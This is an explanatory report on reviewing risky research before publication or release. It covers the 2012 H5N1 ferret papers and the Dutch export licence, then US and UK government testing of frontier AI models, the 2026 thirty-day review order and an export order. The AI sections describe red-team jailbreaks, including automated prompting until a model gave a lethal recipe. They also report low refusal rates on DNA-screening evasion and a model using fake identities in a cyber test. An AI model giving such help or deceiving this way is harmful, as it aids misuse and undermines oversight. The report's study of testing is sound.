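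In a letter of 7 March, printed in the Tweede Kamer's parliamentary record *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), Dutch ministers pointed out that no experts on security or weapons proliferation had attended the meeting. The participants could therefore judge the health benefits of publication much better than the risk that somebody would use the papers to build a weapon.

The American board met again on 29 and 30 March. Its members read revised manuscripts, questioned both authors, received a classified security briefing and saw unpublished data on the virus in the wild. They voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further scientific clarifications.

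NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side. The majority thought the mutations in the revised papers did not produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers would not help anyone do harm in the near future. New field data suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise threatening strains. The majority also feared that other countries would cooperate less on flu if the United States appeared to be withholding useful health information.

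The minority thought that Fouchier's altered virus spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the natural strain, which often kills people. They also doubted that officials could use the findings soon, because existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread, and viruses might evolve differently in nature. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what one set of ferret experiments had shown.

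It is hard to say how much the authors' revisions contributed to the reversal. Charatsis found the extent of the changes unclear, but infers that the authors mostly changed some terms and emphasized the value of the research more. If so, the new evidence and the lack of a workable way to share the details privately probably mattered more. On 20 April NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board that the journals should publish both papers in full.

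### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still needed permission from the Dutch government. European Union law requires a licence to export certain dangerous pathogens, including H5N1, and the technology for producing them. The government held that Fouchier's manuscript contained such technology and that sending it to *Science* in the United States would be an export. The American board could only advise, but Dutch officials could block publication by refusing a licence. The US government did not use its own export controls against either paper.

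Fouchier said he was prepared to publish without an export licence (Scudellari, *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?*). He would have risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015). On 19 April an opposition motion in parliament called on the government to lift its "publication ban" (Van Gerven, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, 2012). Ministers told the lower house that they had not yet decided whether to grant a licence.

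Four days later they gathered thirty experts at the foreign ministry, this time including specialists in security and proliferation. Fouchier applied for the licence the next day, under protest, and received it on 27 April. In *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, Bleker (2012), the responsible state secretary, told parliament that he had taken account of the American board's advice and the US government's decision to accept it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

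The Erasmus Medical Center then went to court to challenge the licence requirement. The European rules exempt "basic scientific research" and information in the public domain, and Fouchier claimed both exemptions. He argued that the team had sought general knowledge about how flu spreads and had relied on published methods and known mutations.

In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem sided with the government. It read the exemptions for basic research and public-domain information narrowly, because the law's main purpose was to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The judges reasoned that the work was not basic research because showing how to make a flu virus transmissible between mammals was a practical goal. They also found that the paper was not public-domain information, because the team's choices had led to new results even though the methods were familiar. They accepted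 that licensing could delay scientific work but gave priority to controlling sensitive knowledge.

The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled this ruling in July 2015 on a procedural ground. Fouchier already had an unconditional licence, so winning would not have improved his position, and the court would not decide a dispute just to guide future cases. The court thought the district court should never have heard the case. As in the American encryption suits, the appeal ended without a decision on whether the licence requirement was lawful.

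### What the delay achieved and what it cost

The papers appeared about seven and eight months after the teams submitted them. Ordinary peer review would have taken part of that time, so the objections delayed publication by somewhat less. In the meantime, the authors clarified their findings, the board saw evidence it had lacked in November, and participants at the WHO meeting examined the idea of shortened papers. The delay did not keep the details secret, and anyone can now read the papers online for free.

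The pause in experiments probably did more harm than the delay in publication. It held up some H5N1 research for a year, and the WHO participants considered research on the virus's transmissibility important for pandemic preparedness. They still supported a longer pause because they wanted governments to settle the safety conditions first.

Charatsis warns that licensing every paper with information on pathogens covered by the European rules would also burden officials and researchers. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 such manuscripts a year. Even a single paper might need several licences if its editor and reviewers worked in different countries outside the EU. Charatsis does see a benefit in the Dutch requirement, which gave the government time to decide and made scientists more aware of how others might misuse their work. But the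 licence came three days after the application and rested partly on the American decision, so the Dutch review probably did not change the outcome.

Participants disagreed about whether the American review had worked. Collins praised the board for its careful recommendations. Board members had earlier credited the researchers, the journals and the government with recognising the danger before publication. This view has some merit, since the journals waited and the board changed its advice when it received new evidence. The virologists who complained of censorship thought the board should not have intervened in this way, and the six dissenters thought its final advice on Fouchier's paper was wrong.

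Other critics objected to the timing. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that serious consideration of the dangers of publishing began only after the submitted papers had reached the board. By then the viruses existed and Fouchier had announced the main result at a conference. The board agreed that someone should have considered the dangers earlier, and its March report recommends identifying such problems near the start of a project, not after the research, "let alone when a manuscript is ready for publication".

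The critics are right about the limits of such a late review. An adviser who first sees a finished paper can still influence which details are published, but cannot undo the experiment or remove the risk that the virus escapes from the laboratory. Other scientists also already know that the experiment worked, which is useful to anyone thinking of repeating it.

### American rules since 2012

The US government had already begun moving its reviews earlier. A policy dated 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's second meeting, introduced regular review of federally funded research on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. In October 2014 the government stopped funding selected "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or deadly, and asked scientists to pause such work. It ended the funding halt in 2017 and began reviewing the riskiest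 proposals individually before paying for them.

President Trump ordered a new round of pauses and reviews in 2025. On 28 July 2026, NIH announced the current rules, the *U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called them the first explicit federal ban on dangerous gain-of-function research (Salgado 2026, *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*).

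The policy bars federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, according to a Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). They include work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system, so the ferret experiments would probably be ineligible today. The rules appear to cover all pathogens, whereas earlier policies applied to particular groups. Researchers and universities must assess the risks before they apply for funding, and an independent board reviews any project that might fall under the ban. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life-science grants for up to five years. The administration also wants to control privately funded research, but needs Congress to pass a law to do so.

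Research is hard to review before it starts because nobody yet knows what the experiment will produce. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long favoured stricter oversight, thinks the policy is so uncertain in practice that it could prove either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. The 40 projects that officials paused in 2025 lend some support to her fear. They remain on hold under the new policy, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

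## Testing agreements with the American and British AI institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test AI models under agreements with the developers. They tend to start only once a company has trained a model and is preparing to release it. Neither can require a company to provide a model, so both depend on what companies choose to share.

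### From pledges to agreements

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and involve outside experts. They did not name a tester or commit to a minimum testing time. That November, after an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Britain created its AI Safety Institute, which could do such testing. According to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), the institute was the world's first government-backed AI safety body. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute under an executive order from President Biden.

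At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. But each company sets its own level and judges whether a model has reached it, and no outsider can overrule that judgment.

These pledges did not give either institute access to any particular model. The US institute arranged access in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with it. Such a memorandum records the parties' intentions and often creates no legal duty. The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses the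 institute. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and narrowed their work to security risks, as Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) recounts. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one became CAISI. By October 2026 the American body had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the agreements predate that change.

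### Who has signed

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to fit the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson told Axios that these two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

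Meta was then the only major American developer without an agreement. In June the administration pressed it to submit its models for voluntary national security reviews. *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described tense negotiations between the company and the Commerce Department. Meta hoped to sign soon, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 24 June 2026), but it is unclear whether it has since done so. The lack of an agreement matters because Meta has published the weights of many of its models, and a developer cannot recall weights once they are published.

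The British agreements are harder to list. The AI Security Institute's website mentions a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, an article on the trade site Knowledge Hub Media, reports that Microsoft signed a parallel agreement with the British. Eastern Eye, a British weekly, reported in August 2026 that the institute tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta before wider deployment. If so, Meta was letting the British government test its models around the time it was still negotiating with the American government.

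CAISI also evaluates models from companies that have not signed testing agreements. It has published evaluations of DeepSeek's models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, all made by Chinese companies. It finished assessing GLM-5.2 after Z.ai released the model with downloadable weights in June 2026. A test completed after release can warn users, but it can't change what the developer has released.

### What happens in a test

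A test begins when the developer gives the institute access to a model. CAISI often receives versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This lets testers find out what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. They can then attack a version with its safeguards on to see how hard it is to get dangerous help from it.

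Anthropic's technical report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows why it is useful to test a model both with and without its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are configurations of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes to a few trusted partners. A tester with access only to Fable 5 could judge how well the safeguards hold, but would learn less about what someone could do after bypassing them or stealing the weights.

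The announcements don't specify how long testing should last or how much technical help the developer must provide. In practice, the time available depends on the launch date, which the company chooses. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 later introduced a thirty-day review, which is also voluntary.

The American centre concentrates on what NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, but the agreements also allow classified testing, and experts from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Other agencies therefore probably lead the classified work, which would fit VandeHei's report that the NSA examines unreleased models.

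Both institutes report their findings to the developer and to their own governments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also informs allied governments about new capabilities and risks. The public learns much less. AISI publishes some of its results and shares its testing methods on an open-source platform called Inspect. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research and that its staff answer informally to the White House.

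The company then decides whether to fix the problem and ask the institute to test again, release the model without fixing it, or wait. NIST describes the purpose of the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements".

### Whether an institute can delay a release

Neither institute can delay a release under its published terms. The American agreements provide for access, testing, research and feedback, but NIST's announcements don mention any approval that a company must wait for. In July 2026, a White House official said, "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). The British tests are also voluntary.

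The institutes can therefore only review and advise. Even their power to review is weak, since a company can withhold a model from the testers and still release it.

NIST announced the American agreements in summaries, which may leave out promises such as a minimum time between handing over a model and launching it. The White House official also made that statement soon after OpenAI agreed to the administration's request to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Even if an institute cannot delay a release itself, its findings may lead other officials to ask for a delay.

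By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Companies often keep a model in-house for their own reasons, such as cost or an unfinished product, so this isn't evidence that CAISI delayed those models.

### What the tests have found

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the clearest recorded case of a test changing a product. According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before the release. CEPA also reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

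UK AISI looks for such faults with a red team, a group that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, describes a 2026 test in which the team asked an unnamed model for instructions to make a lethal mixture. When the model refused, a program sent it thousands of prompts until it gave a full recipe. The team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtained hacking advice. That attack took about six hours, but the whole test may have lasted longer.

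Six hours of work would put off someone who is merely curious, but a criminal group could easily spend a week, though it might lack the red team's skill. Computer Weekly summarises the institute's first report on trends in frontier AI, which covers two years of testing. The testers got around every system's safeguards, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. Companies had therefore made their models harder to misuse without making any of them secure. The institute's feedback may have contributed, but the companies were also working on their own safeguards, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

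UK AISI measured Claude Mythos Preview's cyberattack capability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model tries to carry out an attack from start to finish. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By mid-May the institute had tested a newer version, which succeeded in six of ten, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer version also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

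With only ten attempts each time, the rise from three successes to six could be chance. Solving the second range is better evidence that the model had improved. This complicates testing before release, because the institute tests one version of a model and the company may have a stronger one a month later. The published results also don't identify anything that Anthropic changed in response. The company had already decided to limit Mythos Preview to selected partners, so the tests supported an existing restriction.

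### The White House request of September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, the industry group it had formed around the first Mythos model. It did not give UK AISI access beforehand, although comparable American organisations did get access. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a major model had been released without the institute seeing it.

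Anthropic did not explain the decision. In its launch announcement, it said only that the model was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to more partners in the US and abroad. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) pointed out that the institute had recently reported that Mythos 5 had used fake identities in a cyber test, but Anthropic did not link the two events.

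A more likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). It is unclear from these reports when the White House first made the request, so it may or may not explain what happened to Mythos 5.1.

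The stated aim was to secure US systems first. An unnamed senior official also told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Limiting early access makes some sense, because a model that finds software flaws is most useful to defenders who get it first, and a leak is less likely when fewer people have it. But the added risk from including UK AISI was probably small, since it belongs to a close ally and had been testing unreleased American models for years.

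The British government avoided publicly criticising either Anthropic or Washington. Before the request became known, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" and that Britain would keep testing the most advanced models (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Privately, officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist.

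The two companies acted differently, at least early in the month. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 and, according to Politico, appeared to have agreed to the request so far. OpenAI had let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release at the start of September. This fits the official's description of the policy only if American agencies had finished with Astra first. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to mean that the British would not get these models either, though neither company confirmed this.

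Formally, the White House had asked only to test models before the British institute did. But the British tests have to fit between the end of training and the launch. If the American tests take up that time, the British institute gets the model on the same day as everyone else, too late for its findings to influence the first public version. The request did not delay any release, and it would have made launches quicker for a company that wanted to deal with fewer testers.

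On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision within weeks, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. UK AISI would again have access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) says that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report. If the Telegraph is right, the companies can again share models with UK AISI without offending the administration, though they remain free to refuse.

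In August 2024, by contrast, the US institute planned to develop its advice to Anthropic and OpenAI together with UK AISI. Because UK AISI's access depended on the companies' goodwill, one request from a government that mattered more to them was enough to keep it out, and no agreement had to be cancelled.

### Do tests without a veto only lend approval?

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 episode by arguing that an institute which relies on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". Such an institute may also make a release look safer than it is. A company can tell customers that a government tested its model, and many will assume it passed, usually without knowing what the testers advised or whether the company followed their advice.

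The institutes do not describe their tests as approval. UK AISI says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks, and it works with companies to make their models safer. On this view, the GPT-5 test succeeded without a veto, because users never received the version with those faults. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, has called UK AISI's work "world-leading".

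The GPT-5 repairs are good evidence that advice can improve a model, but weaker evidence about what a company does when following the advice would hurt its business. OpenAI had its own reasons to fix faults that could help somebody make a biological weapon, and it fixed them before launch. None of the tests described here involved a harder case, such as a fault that took three months to repair while a rival was about to launch.

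Even a veto would not help with dangers that a short test misses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting its staff use the model more widely as an agent, meaning a system that carries out long tasks by itself. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored use inside the company. The paper still considers testing before release necessary, but recommends more weight on staged release, continuous monitoring and repeated authorisation.

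Newton-Rex proposes that governments make independent testing compulsory. This would secure the power to review models, which UK AISI lost for a time in September, but would not by itself allow anyone to stop a launch. Jurisdiction would also be a problem. Britain could require tests of models that companies offer to British customers, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States.

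## The thirty-day review in the June 2026 executive order

NIST's announcements of the testing agreements don't specify how long government testers should have with a new model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, an instruction to federal agencies, that specified a period of up to 30 days.

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns defence against hackers. Section 2 directs agencies to strengthen their own networks and set up a clearinghouse for government and industry to find and fix software flaws. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better cybersecurity tools, including some of the most capable AI models. Section 3, which covers the release of new models, serves the same purpose by giving defenders early access to them.

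### How the review works

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to prepare a benchmark and a voluntary framework for working with developers.

The benchmark, a standard set of tests, is classified and measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials also had to choose the score or level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but had modest hacking skills would not qualify.

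The order does not define a covered frontier model any further, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, developers may therefore not know in advance whether their model is covered, and the public had no opportunity to comment on the criteria. The firm also considers it significant that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST, makes the decision.

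Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, they can let officials use it for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. They can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get early access. The order does not specify who decides if a company and the government disagree about a partner.

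### Thirty days before which release?

Under section 3(b), the government gets a model up to 30 days before the date on which developers plan to release it "to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to get the model. Many people believe that the 30 days are counted back from the public release. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, described the period as running "up to 30 days before public release", and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also refers to previews before models reach the public.

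Suppose a company plans to give a model to several banks and utilities on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order, officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. If the order counted the 30 days back from the public release instead, officials would get the model on 2 October, a day after the banks and utilities, which would be too late to use their own tests to decide which partners should receive it.

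The order sets no minimum or maximum length for the partner stage. A company could release the model to everyone a day after its partners receive it, or keep it with them for months. The public's wait after the 30-day review can therefore be much longer than the review itself.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that gives officials three days is still within the terms. The order does not require the government to report its findings by the end of the period, or the company to wait for them. A developer that hears nothing from the NSA can therefore launch, unlike an exporter, who cannot ship while a licence application is unanswered.

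A company can give officials a model while its own staff finish their safety tests, so the government's 30-day review may not delay the launch at all. The review delays a release only if the company would otherwise have been ready to launch before the review ended and agrees to wait.

### What a company can refuse or contest

Section 3(c) bars the use of Section 3 to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company can therefore decline to ask whether its model is covered, refuse to hand it over, or launch it with partners it chooses without violating the order. Officials who wanted to punish the company would need some other legal power.

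Officials have several other ways to delay or block a release. Section 3(c) limits only what they can do under section 3, and section 5(a) preserves every agency's existing legal authority. The export order against Anthropic's models came the same month and rested on export law, so the promise of a voluntary review did not prevent it.

A company that does take part has few means of contesting how officials treat it. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, much like President Clinton's 1995 order on export licences. A developer could not sue under it if the NSA designated its model by mistake, kept it for 45 days or rejected a proposed partner. The order does not set up an internal appeal either, whereas an exporter can appeal a licence denial to the Commerce Department.

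Section 5(c) does not remove rights that come from outside the order. If an agency signed a confidentiality agreement and then leaked details of a model, the company might still be able to sue under the agreement. The terms a company negotiates before handing over a model therefore matter more than the order's assurances. A contract can't fully remove the risk of hacking, however. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems would attract hackers because they would hold sensitive details about many companies' models.

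Commentators disagree about how much the voluntary review will constrain companies. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntarism a "continuing fiction" and feared that officials would use such orders to control other aspects of AI, including content. Lennett (2026) quotes both in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Sanders is right about the text, which lets companies decline to take part. Thierer's objection concerns what happens to companies that decline. Ropes & Gray expects that if most developers take part, the others may face informal pressure or damage to their reputations.

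The government is also a customer, which adds to that pressure. On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. So the agencies that want early access for testing may be buyers too.

### From 90 days to 30

An earlier version, which Trump had planned to sign on 21 May, would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other trusted partners. Some people in industry wanted 14 days, according to an analysis by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. The administration had considered mandatory reviews, Roll Call reported in *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), and some officials had publicly compared the scheme to an "FDA for AI". The FDA, the American drug regulator, must approve a new medicine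 before a company can sell it. But the May draft was voluntary and contained the same ban on licensing as the final order.

The White House had invited leading AI executives to the Oval Office for the ceremony, then cancelled it within hours of the signing. Lennett attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, though BGR's account mentions only Sacks. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", using a mocking name for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Trump explained the cancellation by saying that the order could become a "blocker" and that he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China.

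Musk and Zuckerberg had a direct interest, since each controls a company that develops frontier models. Musk's xAI had agreed to testing by CAISI just over two weeks earlier, so he evidently did not object to every government test. A 90-day review by the NSA requires much more than the CAISI agreement appears to. The leading companies are so close together that a developer could lose most of its lead by waiting 90 days.

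The order that Trump signed in private on 2 June was nearly the same as the May draft. Apart from the shorter review, BGR found one notable change. The May draft called for consulting NIST's director directly, while the final order calls for consulting the Commerce Secretary "through" that director, which gives a cabinet member a formal role. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result a "minor win" for the technology industry. In his view, Sacks succeeded in delaying the order, but the government still defines which models are covered and helps choose the partners. Cooksey works for a lobbying firm, but his comparison fits the two texts.

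The length of the review was worth bargaining hard over, even though no company has to accept one, because it affects how much time officials can reasonably ask for. If the order had said 90 days, an official who requested two months would have been asking for less than the maximum. Under the signed version, which says 30, the same request exceeds what the President set out, and a company can point this out when it refuses.

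### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August the White House said they had met the deadline, but would not describe the contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished version with these three companies, Microsoft and others.

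The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the administration nevertheless planned to share the framework's details only with participating companies. An official said that the details being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Whether the government should keep such rules secret is part of the question of what makes a delay legitimate.

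Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people briefed on the August meetings, cited in Axios' *Scoop*. They said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose weights the developer does not release) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". "National security risk" could cover biological weapons as well as hacking, which would make the framework broader than the order in that respect. It is also unclear how this loose definition fits with the classified benchmark, which is supposed to supply a threshold.

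Excluding open models leaves a large gap, because a review before release matters most when nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The framework reportedly also says that nothing in it should restrict an open model after its release. There are practical reasons for the exclusion. Many strong open models come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to submit them to the NSA. Ropes & Gray notes that developers in friendlier countries might also face objections at home if they gave a model to an American intelligence agency for secret tests. But these reasons don't apply to an American company that plans to publish its weights. Every open model is also closed until its developer publishes it, and the reports don't explain how officials would treat a company that hasn't decided whether to publish.

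The framework also has security rules for the review period. Companies or agencies would keep the model in a high-security environment, record in detail who used it and limit employees' access, though the account does not specify whose employees. If the limit applies only to government staff, it is an ordinary precaution against leaks. If it applies to the developer's staff, the review could interrupt the company's internal use of the model, and losing its best model for a month might hurt a developer more than a month's delay in selling it.

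Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. This avoids a problem UK AISI had with Claude Mythos Preview, when a stronger version appeared soon after the first tests. However, testing a nearly finished model leaves less time to fix it. A company that learns of a serious fault on day 25 must postpone its launch or release the model with the fault.

Several other points were still unsettled in early August. Reviewers would come from various parts of the administration. Nobody outside the administration knew which trusted partners would qualify, or whether they could include foreign governments. Companies with less advanced models seemed likely to fall outside the framework, which would spare them the work but might also leave them without early warning of what the government considers dangerous.

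### Which models the government has reviewed

Within days of the order, OpenAI said it would take part in the review (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Later in June, while still designing the framework, officials asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

The clearest reported use of the review since August concerns GPT-6 Astra. In early August, OpenAI could not rule out from its own tests that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in the company's safety rules. It slowed the model's development and added tests and security measures. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. This means that, with suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

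The following day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the administration's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). On 3 September the company released Astra to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, with paying users due to follow "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Because the planned gap was so short, it made little difference for this model whether the 30 days were counted back from the partners' release or the public one.

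Altman did not say how long the review took. A full 30-day review before 3 September was just possible if it began on 4 August, the day officials presented the framework to companies. The public evidence does not suggest that the review delayed the launch. OpenAI attributed the slower schedule to its own safety rules, and a White House official said that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The government may have done its tests during a delay that OpenAI had already chosen.

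Less is documented about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI again rated the model critical for cybersecurity, and also discusses findings by UK AISI. It is unclear whether American officials reviewed the model under the framework. OpenAI's rating does not show whether they did, because the NSA uses its own secret threshold.

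SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the same model, and its schedule gives some idea of what a reviewer can do in less than 30 days. It received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026). One of its tests asks a model to help get dangerous sequences past the screening that companies apply to DNA orders. With its separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1 per cent of these requests. OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused all of them, and SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, 18 days after receiving access. A fault that took months of retraining to fix could not be repaired within the government's 30 days.

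It is also unclear whether the government reviewed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4 under the framework. Both companies commented on the draft, but commenting did not commit them to submitting any particular model.

A model could go through the review without any public account of it. The order doesn't require the government or the developer to announce a review, the benchmark is classified, and participants may have promised not to disclose the results. Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. VandeHei says the administration rejected or pulled back unnamed models. Those models may have gone through this review, but nothing public confirms it.

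## The export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump's executive order offered developers a voluntary review, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody that evening, and the department lifted the requirement eighteen days later. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

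### From the launch to the letter

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. A person close to Anthropic said that officials had also approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). No law required approval, so it is unclear who gave it or what it covered.

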